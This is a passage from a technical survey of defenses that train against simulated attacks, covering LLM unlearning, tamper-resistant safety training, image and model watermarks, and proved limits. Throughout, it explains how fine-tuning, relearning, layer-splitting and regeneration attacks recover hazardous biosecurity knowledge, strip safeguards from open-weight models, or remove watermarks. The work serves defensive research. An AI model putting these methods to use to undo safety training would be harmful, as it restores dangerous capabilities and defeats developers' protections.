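Neither group tested its method thoroughly enough to show that it withstands an informed attacker. Both also tuned their defenses against the main attack they used to score them. Sondej and colleagues ran 30 trials per method and chose the settings that gave the lowest answer probability after fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues chose how many directions to avoid based partly on accuracy after relearning. The RepSelect comparison is at least fair in that every method got the same tuning.

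### What has changed since 2024

The newer methods put less effort into simulating an attacker and more into choosing where to make the change. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly alters the directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In a simplified linear model, they derive the share that an attacker recovers in direction *k* after *T* steps as roughly

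$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where σ<sub>*k*</sub>² is the variance of the activations in that direction and *c* is a constant. Changes in low-variance directions therefore last longer, though by this formula they don't last forever. (The paper argues separately that an attacker can't reconstruct facts specific to single examples, however long the training.) Sondej and colleagues found the same overlap in the weights. Within the directions they analyzed, a fine-tuning attacker made 34% of its change in the 50 most prominent ones. Existing unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of theirs in the same place, and RepSelect about 6%.

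Chen and colleagues give a related reason why FRP is durable. Fine-tuning can change a weight only if the attacker's data activates its input, so changes to weights used mainly for the forgotten text should survive training on other text. The argument is weaker when the attacker has some of the forgotten text, as Chen and colleagues' results with mixed data confirm.

On Deeb and Roger's test, these methods are a clear improvement. After 100 passes, MCU combined with MLP Breaking and CIR had regained about a fifth of the original model's advantage over guessing in cybersecurity and about 4% in biosecurity, while NPO had regained practically all of it in both. This is the best evidence so far that unlearning can remove facts, or at least prevent ordinary fine-tuning from recovering them, but the attacks were the developers' own.

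RepSelect's results also show when simulating an attacker helps. Before calculating its update, the method fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the material to be forgotten, which brings out behavior that the model normally suppresses, and then discards the adapter. Omitting this step made no difference for biosecurity and cybersecurity facts, which the model states readily, but it removed between 14% and 66% of the benefit for sycophancy, animal abuse and facts about real people.

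Harmful tendencies remain much harder to unlearn than facts. After an attack by plain fine-tuning, the Llama model treated with RepSelect gave abusive answers an average probability of 0.178 per token, higher than the original model's 0.156 before any attack. Sondej and colleagues point out that small reductions per token compound, so any particular 50-token answer is far less likely than in an attacked model without RepSelect. But many other answers would usually serve an attacker just as well.

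## Watermarks trained to withstand simulated removal

Developers of watermarks also train against simulated attacks. An image watermark takes a few hours to train on one graphics card, so researchers can retrain it with some attacks left out, which is rarely practical for a language model. These experiments have produced some of the clearest cases of overfitting to the simulated attack, and a few in which training against one attack weakened the watermark against another.

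Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, introduced the joint training of encoder and decoder that most image watermarks still use. Write *E* for the encoder, *D* for the decoder, *x* for the picture, *m* for the message (here 30 bits long) and *a* for a distortion from the noise layer between the two networks. The training objective is then

$$\min_{E,D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,m,\,a\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{sim}}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L}\lVert m-D(a(E(x,m)))\rVert^2+\tfrac{\lambda_I}{N}\lVert x-E(x,m)\rVert^2+\lambda_G\,L_G(E(x,m))\Big].$$

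*L* is the number of bits and *N* is the number of pixel values. The first term serves as the safety loss because it is high when the decoder misreads the damaged picture. The other two terms keep the mark invisible. *L*<sub>G</sub> comes from a third network, whose task is to distinguish marked pictures from originals. This network is a kind of opponent, but it is not a simulated attacker because it looks for the mark without trying to remove it.

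The distortions in the noise layer include blurring, cropping the image to 3.5% of its area, replacing some marked pixels with the originals, and JPEG compression. Gradients must pass through the noise layer to reach the encoder, but JPEG's rounding step blocks them, so Zhu and colleagues trained on two smooth imitations of JPEG instead. After real JPEG compression, a model trained without distortions recovered 50% of the watermark's bits correctly, which is no better than guessing, while one trained on imitation JPEG recovered 85%. The protection therefore carried over to real JPEG despite its small difference from the imitation.

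A watermark trained on all the distortions in turn survived them nearly as well as watermarks trained on just one. When only a square patch of marked pixels remained, its decoder recovered 94% of the bits, compared with 97% for a watermark trained on that distortion alone. The mark also became more visible. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the marked picture is closer to the original, fell from 44.6 to 33.6 decibels in the brightness channel, or roughly 13 times the squared error. The tests varied the strength of the distortions but included only types used in training.

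### A fixed list or a trained opponent

*A Brief Survey on Deep Learning Based Data Hiding* (2021) describes two methods that search for the watermark's weak point instead of averaging over distortions as HiDDeN does. Wen and Aydore's, from 2019, picks whichever distortion and strength on a fixed list does the most damage to the decoder. Luo and colleagues' DADW, from 2020, trains a second network to produce the damage. Leaving out the terms for image quality, its objective is

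$$\min_{E,D}\;\max_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,m}\,\lVert m-D(a_\psi(E(x,m)))\rVert^2,$$

where ψ stands for the weights of the distorting network. The survey reports that this bilevel training helped against noise-like damage but made the watermark noticeably worse against cropping and blur, two distortions its developers already knew about.

*Adversarial Shallow Watermarking* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASW, a method that simulates no attack, and compares it with DADW. ASW uses a small decoder with random, untrained weights. To mark a picture, it adjusts the pixels until the decoder outputs the message. The table gives the share of bits each method decoded wrongly after distortions that neither was trained on. Guessing would get 50% of the bits wrong, so at that rate the message is lost.

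| Distortion | DADW | ASW |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 18.3% | 13.6% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.06 | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 15% of pixels | 22.9% | 15.3% |
| Width halved | 32.9% | 0.0% |
| Small change of hue | 6.0% | 27.7% |
| Large change of hue | 57.6% | 53.6% |

ASW did better on every test except hue, and its pictures were closer to the originals (37.4 decibels versus 33.7). It also read blurred pictures almost perfectly, while MBRS and FIN, which were trained on fixed lists of distortions that didn't include blur, got about 10% and 30% of the bits wrong. Both were trained on JPEG compression, and both beat ASW on it.

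This is weaker evidence than it seems that simulating attacks makes a watermark generalize worse, because ASW's design was partly tuned to the test distortions. Its decoder begins by averaging small blocks of pixels, which helps it handle blur and resizing. Without that step, its error under strong blur rose from 4.8% to 28.5%. The developers chose the block size as a compromise between several of the distortions they later used for testing. DADW's code was also unavailable, so they copied its figures from the original paper.

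A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect better. The developers split the pixels into two complementary sets and made two noise patterns of equal strength, one for each set. They trained versions of HiDDeN with only the first pattern and tested them on both. Deeper decoders made fewer errors on the first pattern and more on the second. The patterns differ only in which pixels they change, so this is close to a pure case of overfitting to the simulated attack. The developers' explanation is that a deep network amplifies small changes in its input, and training suppresses this only for the changes it includes.

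### Leaving ordinary distortions out

In *Meta-FC*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained five watermark designs on eight distortions, and then again on only four kinds of noise and blur. Both experiments tested cropping and dropout (replacing scattered marked pixels with the originals) at the same strength, which was higher than any used in training. Comparing the two experiments shows how much accuracy the designs lost when a distortion was left out of training. The figures are the share of bits read correctly.

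| Design | Crop, trained on milder crops | Crop, left out | Dropout, trained on milder dropout | Dropout, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.3% | 82.8% |
| MBRS | 91.9% | 89.5% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| FIN | 81.2% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| SepMark | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| DERO | 95.7% | 94.2% | 96.2% | 93.9% |

Apart from StegaStamp under dropout, the differences are below three points, and some of that may be because the marks were not equally visible in the two experiments. Leaving JPEG out of training hurt MBRS much more. It read only 60.3% of the bits correctly at JPEG quality 50, compared with 84.0% at the harsher quality 30 when training included JPEG. *SiGRRW* (2026) also reports weaker resistance to JPEG or blur when training omitted that distortion.

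A detector that looks for a known 64-bit message has to allow for chance matches. If the bits read from an unmarked picture are like coin flips, about one such picture in a thousand will match the message on 45 or more bits. To keep false alarms to that rate, the detector has to require about 70% of the bits to be correct. If only 60% are correct in marked pictures, it would miss most of them.

Meta-FC tries to prepare the encoder and decoder for unfamiliar distortions. In each batch, it sets one distortion aside and makes a trial update to both networks using the others. It then scores the trial version on the distortion it set aside, and changes the original weights to lower the losses on both that distortion and the others. The trial update is the defender's own training step, so Meta-FC simulates meeting an unfamiliar distortion, not an attacker's optimization.

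This raised average accuracy on distortions outside the training list from 88.6% to 90.9%. Setting a distortion aside accounted for nearly all of the gain, since training on several distortions at once alone added only 0.4 points. MBRS improved from 60.3% to 73.7% on JPEG, which brought the average picture back above the detector's threshold. Training took about 60% longer. However, all of the unfamiliar distortions were ordinary edits, and the paper concedes that no training strategy alone can make a watermark fully resistant to entirely new kinds of attack.

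### When simulation weakens the mark

Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026), in *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, report that training against a distortion made a watermark worse at withstanding it. They trained an encoder and decoder without any distortions, froze the encoder, and fine-tuned three copies of the decoder, each on a different list of distortions. With the encoder frozen, the gradient no longer has to pass through the distortion, so the developer can train on real JPEG and video compression instead of imitations. The table gives the share of bits each decoder misread.

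| Test | Original decoder | Trained on color changes and blur | The same plus video compression | The same plus JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video compression (H.264, mild) | 10.9% | 13.2% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 28.8% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 5% of pixels | 40.5% | 7.5% | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Light blur | 1.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The decoder trained on video compression made almost twice as many errors under that compression as a decoder trained without it. Bistroń and Piotrowski argue that the encoder, also trained without compression, puts the message in faint details that compression discards, and that no decoder can recover those details. This explains why the training didn't help, but not why it increased errors, since the original decoder still read 89% of the bits correctly. They attribute the increase to giving the decoder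 a goal it can't reach, which they say adds noise to every update and pulls the decoder toward worse solutions, but they label this an interpretation.

No decoder had trained on salt-and-pepper noise, but training on color changes and blur still cut the errors it caused from 40.5% to 7.5%. Adding compression to the training erased that improvement. The color-and-blur training also raised errors from 23.4% to 36.9% when the picture was shrunk to 90% of its size. Adding an attack to TAR's training had improved its results against the other attacks, but these decoders show that a developer can't count on that.

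The developer also can't choose the list by how much each distortion changes the picture. Halving the brightness and cropping to half the area changed the pictures by nearly the same amount, as measured by PSNR, but the original decoder misread 0.01% of the bits after the brightness change and 49.3% after the crop. Across 31 distortions, Bistroń and Piotrowski found practically no relation between the change to the picture and the damage to the message. This watermark stores its bits in a grid of blocks, and cropping shifts the grid, so the decoder reads each bit from the wrong place. Designs that spread each bit over the whole picture may behave differently.

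### Marks in a model's own weights

Developers also watermark models to prove ownership. They train an image classifier to give a chosen answer to certain pictures, such as "airplane" for any picture with the word TEST printed on it. If a competitor's service makes the same odd mistake, the competitor probably copied the model. The owner only needs to send pictures to the service to check for the watermark, but the thief has the weights and can change them, as in the attacks on language models.

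Gan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, found that the weights around an ordinary marked model contain many models that are just as accurate but lack the mark. Moving the weights by 3% of their total length in the worst direction was enough to reach one. Their defense searches for such neighbors during training and restores the mark in them:

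$$\min_{\theta}\;L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert}L_{\text{mark}}(\theta+\delta).$$

This has the same form as unlearning with SAM, including the single full-length step in the steepest direction. The limit ε was 2% of the length of the weights. Gan and colleagues tested the result on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, giving the attacker a fifth of the original training data. The middle columns show how many of the special pictures still got the planted answer.

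| Attack | No simulation | Random changes to the weights | Worst-case changes | Ordinary accuracy afterwards, worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.8% | 27.0% | 96.6% | 91.7% |
| Pruning inactive neurons, then fine-tuning | 74.6% | 54.2% | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| Pruning neurons sensitive to weight changes | 25.3% | 27.4% | 99.6% | 88.9% |
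| Attention distillation | 48.1% | 29.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Moving along a path between two versions | 16.6% | 30.0% | 84.7% | 89.1% |
| Reconstructing the trigger and resetting neurons | 21.0% | 19.8% | 68.6% | 91.1% |

The column for random changes serves as a control. Both defenses disturb the weights during training, but only one searches for the worst disturbance. The random version did worse than no simulation against four of the six attacks, so the benefit comes from the search. The benefit also held for changes much larger than those simulated. A short run of fine-tuning moved an ordinary watermarked model by 14% of the length of its weight vector, seven times the simulated limit.

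SAM gave unlearned language models far less protection. One likely reason is that the thief in most of these tests doesn't know the trigger and trains only on ordinary pictures, so the training doesn't directly target the mark. Someone relearning deleted knowledge, by contrast, trains on exactly the material the defender suppressed. The table's last row fits this explanation, because the attack that did the most damage first tries to work out the trigger. When the trigger was a noise pattern instead of the word TEST, this attack cut the planted answers to 3.2% and left ordinary accuracy at 90.7%. When the special pictures came from another dataset, with no pattern to reconstruct, 94.5% of the planted answers survived.

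The protection was weaker on a harder set of photographs from ImageNet. With the word TEST as the trigger, only 57.6% of the planted answers survived fine-tuning, 32.0% survived attention distillation, and 21.5% survived pruning with fine-tuning. Using pictures from another dataset as triggers again worked much better, and at least 82.0% of the planted answers survived every attack. These better figures are a fairer measure of the method because an owner can choose the trigger. Some of the attacks don't count because they damaged the model too much for a thief to want it. One form of pruning left 95.5% of a noise-triggered mark in place but cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 71.5% to 30.7%.

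An early version of this defense failed because its simulated attack differed from a real one in one technical detail. Modern image classifiers often use batch normalization, which rescales their internal activations using the average and spread of the current batch of pictures. Gan and colleagues at first ran the simulated attack on batches that contained only special pictures, whereas a thief fine-tunes on ordinary ones. After fine-tuning, the resulting model kept just 24.2% of its planted answers, less than half the share kept by a model trained without any simulation. Using the statistics of ordinary pictures in the simulation raised the figure to 96.6%, with the same kind and size of attack and the same search method. A developer who tested only inside the faulty simulation might not have noticed the problem.

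Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a real thief has to preserve the model's accuracy, not stay within a set distance of its weights. They use distance because they can't express the accuracy limit in a formula. They also left out model extraction, in which the thief trains a new model on the stolen model's answers, because they say it usually needs a lot of data. Attention distillation is a milder test because it starts from the marked weights. An extracted model never has those weights, so training the watermark to survive near them gives little reason to expect the new model to inherit it.

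### Watermarks in open language models

A text watermark usually works by slightly changing how a language model chooses each next word, so that a detector can later find a statistical pattern in the text. Someone who downloads the model's weights can remove the watermark by having the model choose words in the ordinary way. Researchers have therefore tried to train the pattern into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) proposed durability as a requirement for such watermarks, tested existing ones and a new variant, and concluded that none was truly durable.

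People often merge models by averaging their weights, hoping to combine the models' skills. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) tests its watermarks on merges with several fine-tuned models, on repeated merges, and on three merging methods. It concludes that merging with the unwatermarked base model works as a stand-in for the worst case.

That finding could save developers a lot of testing, since one easily computed merge would represent many. It is also plausible, because averaging with the base model moves every weight back toward a model that never had the watermark. This change can be much larger than the small steps in Gan and colleagues' simulation. The attacker needs a copy of the unmarked base model, which is available whenever the developer started from a public one.

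### Regeneration and the removal contest

Most watermark training simulates distortions that damage a picture. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead add random noise to drown out the mark, then use a denoising program or a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture. On four watermarks hidden in the pixels, this attack left fewer detectable marks and better-looking pictures than earlier attacks. Zhao and colleagues support this with a formal proof that such watermarks can be removed, and suggest marking what a picture depicts instead of its exact pixels.

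The attacker doesn't need the model that made the picture. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public image generator, to attack pictures made by the newer version 2.1. A later attack, CtrlRegen, starts the reconstruction from pure noise, so none of the marked picture's pixels carry over directly. The noise layer in HiDDeN contains nothing similar. Bistroń and Piotrowski add that regeneration gets stronger as generative models improve, while the damage from a given JPEG setting stays the same. A picture published today keeps the same watermark, which may have to survive a regenerator built several years later.

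Developers have responded by adding the missing attack to the training, as TAR's developers did with abliteration. *RecoverMark* (2026), a watermark for pictures of faces, includes in its distortion layer a published regeneration attack that had removed nearly every watermark in the attack's own experiments. The developer still has to choose a particular regenerator to train against, and a watermark that survives that one may not survive another that starts from pure noise.

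A watermark's accuracy after ordinary edits is a poor guide to how well it survives deliberate removal. *FiLM-CAM* (2026) reports that its watermark kept 96.0% of the bits on average across a broad set of common distortions. The paper tests deliberate removal separately on WAVES, a benchmark that includes single and repeated regeneration as well as adversarial attacks.

*Erasing the Invisible*, a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, tested how well people could remove invisible watermarks from images. Contestants had no information about the watermark in the black-box track and some in the "beige-box" track. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes the entry that won both tracks. The paper concludes that attackers can remove very different kinds of watermark while preserving the images' visual quality, even in the black-box setting.

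StegaStamp's developers trained its watermark to survive being printed and photographed. In Meta-FC's experiments, the watermark lost no bits under blur three times as strong as the blur in its training. But a deliberate attack, described in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), removed it from all 150 test pictures. The attack came fifth out of 65 in a contest, with a quality loss of 0.130 on the contest's scale, where zero is best.

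### Attackers who can't see the detector

The image results resemble those for fine-tuning defenses. Leaving an attack out of the simulation sometimes makes a defense highly vulnerable to it, and adding the attack usually removes most of that vulnerability. More of the same distortion is easier to withstand than a new kind, much as TAR withstood longer fine-tuning better than a new order of data.

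Someone attacking an open-weight model can measure the result of every attempt, but someone erasing an image watermark often has only the picture. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with secret messages suggest how much this can matter. When an analyst had the encoder's weights, a detection program identified marked pictures with 98% accuracy. When the analyst knew the design and the training data but had to train other copies of the encoder, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. That test measured detection rather than removal, and regeneration doesn't require finding the watermark. But without the detector, the attacker can't try 96 versions and keep the one that worked. Contestants at NeurIPS submitted their pictures through a scoring site, so they may have had more feedback than a real attacker would.

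An attacker who has the detector can run an adaptive attack, adjusting the pixels until the decoder fails. The best target is 50% of the bits decoded correctly, not 0%, because a message with every bit reversed is as recognizable as the original. MLAC's classifier could likewise swap its two labels without losing any information. If a company publishes its detector so that anyone can check a picture, attackers can use it to run this attack.

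Secrecy also lets the defender keep improving the decoder after the pictures are out. A developer who has released a model's weights can't do anything similar. Bistroń and Piotrowski froze their encoder, so the marks stayed the same, and retrained only the decoder. This recovered most of the bits lost to salt-and-pepper noise but none of those lost to compression. Regenerated pictures may have no mark left for a decoder to read.

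## What has been proved about the limits

Unlike a test, a proof can cover whole classes of attacks and defenses, but only under assumptions that may not hold for a method like TAR or for a watermark.

### From a low average to the worst attack

TAR's training lowers the average loss over its simulated attacks. If there are *m* equally likely attacks, the loss is never negative, and the average is ε, then no simulated attack can have a loss above *m*ε. With six attacks and an average of 0.01, the worst loss is at most 0.06. This average puts no limit on the loss for an attack outside the set, because training measures the loss only at the weights that the simulated attacks produce, and another attack produces different weights.

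A limit requires an extra assumption, such as a loss that changes little between similar attacked models. Suppose that two attacked models whose weights are a distance *d* apart have losses that differ by at most *Kd*, and that every attack in the wider set ends within a distance *r* of where some simulated attack ends. Then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{wide}}}L_{\text{safety}}(a(\theta))\;\le\;m\varepsilon+Kr.$$

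This is useful only if *K* and *r* are both small. When TAR's training left out one order of the data, an attack that used that order undid most of the protection. Either that attack must have ended far from the simulated ones, or the loss must have changed steeply between them.

A developer could instead minimize the worst loss within a fixed distance of the released weights. If the developer could find the true maximum, it would bound the loss for every attack that stayed within that distance, simulated or not. But sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and similar methods only estimate the maximum, and a single ordinary fine-tuning step can move the weights beyond that distance. Defenses that simulate no attacker have no general guarantee either.

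### What a short simulation rewards

A longer run of a simulated attack is also outside the set, and research on tuning learning rates gives a specific reason to expect trouble from it. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied algorithms that tune a learning rate by training for a few steps and checking the loss. These algorithms choose rates that are far too small for a long run, which they call *short-horizon bias*.

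In Wu and colleagues' model problem, the loss is a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and the gradients are noisy. The noise makes the weights jitter in the steep directions, so lowering the learning rate reduces the loss at once, but it also nearly stops progress in the shallow directions, which matter more later. In a bowl with 1,000 directions, choosing the best settings one step at a time gave a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, while planning for all 250 steps gave 4.25. On a small image classifier, a schedule tuned on 100-step runs had a training loss after 20,000 steps more than a thousand times as high as one tuned on 20,000-step runs. The bias toward short-term gains disappeared when the gradients had no noise or the bowl was equally steep in every direction.

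These experiments tuned learning rates, not defenses, so applying them to TAR is an analogy. But the earlier toy example, extended to many weights, shows a similar bias for a defender, even without noise. Suppose the defender moves the weights a fixed distance from the bottom of the harmful loss and can choose the direction. In a direction with curvature *h*, the harmful loss after *k* attack steps is proportional to

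$$h(1-\alpha h)^{2k}.$$

Steeper directions start with a higher loss, but that loss falls faster. The best steepness for a *k*-step simulation is *h* = 1/(α(2*k* + 1)), so a defender who simulates 64 steps will prefer a direction almost eight times as steep as the best one for 500 steps. Compared with that shallower direction, the steeper one leaves 3.3 times as much harmful loss at step 64 but less than a hundredth as much by step 500.

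The bias is a reason to test defenses well past the simulated length, but it does not prove that short simulations must fail. TAR's protection lasted well beyond 64 steps in its developers' tests.

### Making the loss too steep to train on

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, treat resistance to fine-tuning as a problem of slowing down the attacker's training. For a convex loss, the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after

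$$k\ge\sqrt{\frac{2L\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

steps. Here θ₀ is the released weights, θ<sub>*</sub> is the attacker's goal, and *L* limits how sharply the loss curves. A defender could try to increase the distance to the goal, but fine-tuning usually starts close to it. Trapping the attacker at a bad stopping point is also unpromising, because such points are rare in large networks and hard to find. That leaves *L*.

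*L* is connected to the weights through singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and together form the matrix's spectrum. *L* is at least as large as the top singular value of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove that this value is at least the top singular value of a weight matrix multiplied by factors that depend on the other layers. Unless those factors are tiny, a weight matrix with a large top singular value makes the loss curve sharply.

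SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a huge number and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model's answers stay practically the same, but small changes to its weights now have enormous effects. An attacker therefore has to take tiny training steps, and with a large enough multiplier, the steps become too small to be useful. SpecDef doesn't simulate an attack, and applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model took under 15 seconds.

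The table shows how many fine-tuning steps an attacker needed to reach 60% on biosecurity questions at four learning rates.

| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO with SAM | Not in 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | Not in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| SpecDef, multiplier of 10,000 | Model broke | Model broke | Model broke | Model broke |

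TAR again lasted longer than RepNoise, but 66 steps is a poor result, because TAR trains against simulated attacks of 64 steps and the learning rate here was between the two it simulates. The scores aren't directly comparable with those of TAR's developers, because the undefended model started at 48.2% here and about 70% in their tests. The 60% target is also above the 48.2% starting score, so the attack taught the models something new as well as restoring what they had lost. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their model trained on filtered data for 10,000 steps in their own tests, but here it reached the target in 126 steps at the highest learning rate.

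SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning of an unmodified Llama model took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness score of 0.6. With a multiplier of 1,000, the average run ended after 33 steps with a score of 0.67, although at least one run damaged the model. Of the multipliers tested, only one million kept harmfulness low at this learning rate.

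### Undoing it with a larger model

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognizes SpecDef's extra layers can merge them back into their neighbors. They didn't try to hide the layers, because they also proved that an informed attacker could undo a hidden version.

The first theorem covers networks that alternate weight matrices with fixed activation functions. If the inputs are bounded and the activation functions have bounded slopes and curvature, only the weight matrices can raise the loss's curvature without limit. A defender who wants to make training arbitrarily slow therefore has to increase the matrices' singular values.

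The second theorem shows how an attacker can reverse this. If the largest singular value in any of the *n* weight matrices is *M*, an attacker can reduce it to *M*<sup>1/*k*</sup> by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* linear layers, without changing the model's answers. The proof replaces each matrix that has large singular values with *k* matrices that have smaller ones and the same product. For example, three matrices whose largest singular value is 100 can replace one whose largest is one million. The model grows linearly with *k*, but the *k* that the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier. The attacker must know or suspect what the defender did, be able to change the model's architecture, and have enough memory to train the larger model. The result extends to common modern architectures under further technical conditions.

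The experiments fit the theorem well. In a Llama model with one altered layer, fine-tuning worked whenever the stretch left in each factor was about 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. Three added layers were enough to undo a multiplier of one billion.

Altering every layer increased the computing resources needed. SpecDef itself enlarged a model from 360 million weights to 876 million. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 then took about four times as many weights again, and undoing one of ten million took about ten times as many. In the largest case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

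### Whether the theorem covers TAR

Rosati and colleagues prove their limit only for defenses that raise curvature by enlarging the singular values of the weights, though their main text describes it as applying to any open-weight method that slows harmful training. TAR does not work by enlarging singular values. In the defended models they examined, including TAR and RepNoise, no weight matrix had a singular value above about 15, and the spectra closely matched the original model's. They therefore write in an appendix that their framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

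They suspect that these defenses instead create flat regions, where the harmful loss changes little in the directions that fine-tuning follows. To test this, they made the loss slightly steeper before attacking the defended models. TAR's model had reached 30.2% after 510 steps, but with the steeper loss it averaged 51.0% after 70, though at least one run broke the model. RepNoise's model went from 45.9% to 63.0% in 26 steps. But the same change made the attack on an undefended model five times as fast, so the speed-up alone doesn't show that the defenses rely on flatness. Flatness also can't be the whole explanation for TAR, because Qi and colleagues saw its gradients explode in the first few steps of some attacks.

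TAR-like training is thus outside the proved limit. That leaves open whether some wider set of simulated attacks could produce durable protection.

### Condition numbers

SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, whereas *model immunization* aims to block only the harmful kind. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, measure resistance with the Hessian's condition number κ, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. When κ is large, the loss is a long, narrow valley, in which a step short enough for the steep walls makes little progress along the floor. For a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl with no flat directions) and a suitable fixed step size, gradient descent satisfies

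$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2\le\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

The analysis covers a linear model with squared-error loss, and an attacker who leaves the released model θ frozen and trains only a linear layer on its outputs. The model counts as immunized if κ, the condition number of the loss's Hessian, is much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw data and no larger for the ordinary task, and if performance on the ordinary task is preserved. With *X* as the harmful inputs, the attacker's Hessian is θᵀ*X*ᵀ*X*θ, so the defender can shape it through θ, but θ also shapes the ordinary task. If the two datasets vary in the same directions, in the same order of strength, no θ can make one task harder and the other easier. The method also improved resistance in two kinds of deep image classifier, which the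 theory doesn't cover.

The inequality has a weakness as a security argument because it limits how slow the attacker can be, not how fast. If the attacker's starting weights are wrong only in the steepest direction, one step of size 1/σ<sub>max</sub> reaches the optimum, however large κ is.

### Why plateaus matter too

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, therefore derive a bound in the other direction. Still assuming a strongly convex loss and gradient descent on all the data at once, they show that for κ above 2 and all but very small learning rates, the harmful loss after *T* steps satisfies

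$$L_T-L^*\ge c^{T}(L_0-L^*)-B\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}c^{\,T-1-i}\lVert\nabla L(\theta_i)\rVert^2,\qquad c=\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^3,$$

where *L*<sup>*</sup> is the lowest possible loss and *B* depends on the learning rate and the curvature. (The published sum omits the first gradient, but the argument in the proof includes it.) A large κ keeps *c* close to 1, so the first term stays high. Large gradients can still cancel it. The bound therefore guarantees slow progress only if κ is large and the gradients stay small throughout the attack, as they would on a plateau.

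BECON, the training method based on this result, adds a plateau term, much like Booster's, that penalizes how far one simulated harmful step lowers the loss. Two other terms are meant to raise κ. They use the sizes of gradients on small groups of harmful examples as a proxy for curvature, which would take more compute to measure directly. Training flattens the loss only near the released weights, but the bound involves gradients along the attacker's whole path.

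Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning it on three ordinary tasks with 20% harmful examples mixed in. The table shows the share of harmful answers after fine-tuning.

| Defense | Mathematics | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal training | 23.9% | 36.3% | 34.6% |
| Condition-number terms only | 20.1% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| Plateau term only | 8.9% or 10.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
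| Both | 3.7% | 11.2% | 13.6% |

The paper gives two figures for the plateau term on mathematics. The mathematics results support the theory, because raising the condition number κ alone did little. On the other two tasks, the condition-number terms accounted for nearly all of the effect. The theorem shows that a high condition number is not always enough, but how much a plateau adds in practice depends on the task.

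BECON also did well against small relearning attacks. Unlearning with NPO lowered Zephyr-7B's biosecurity accuracy to 26%. Three passes of relearning raised it to 51% with NPO alone but left it at 26% with BECON added. With 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON, which is better than the 55% Fan and colleagues reported for SAM with the same model and number of examples. But the attacker updated the weights once every four examples, so one pass over 60 examples is only 15 updates, and the tests used a single learning rate.

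In a separate test of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, longer training or a higher learning rate overcame BECON's protection. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.0% after 5 passes over the data to 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. Raising the learning rate fivefold, from 0.00001 to 0.00005, increased the share from 1.0% to 34.3%. Booster, which has no condition-number terms, did slightly better than BECON at five of the six attack lengths and slightly worse at five of the six learning rates, so adding those terms made little difference for open weights. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, and they don't guarantee that it works against all attacks or kinds of harmful data.

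### A limit for every strong watermark

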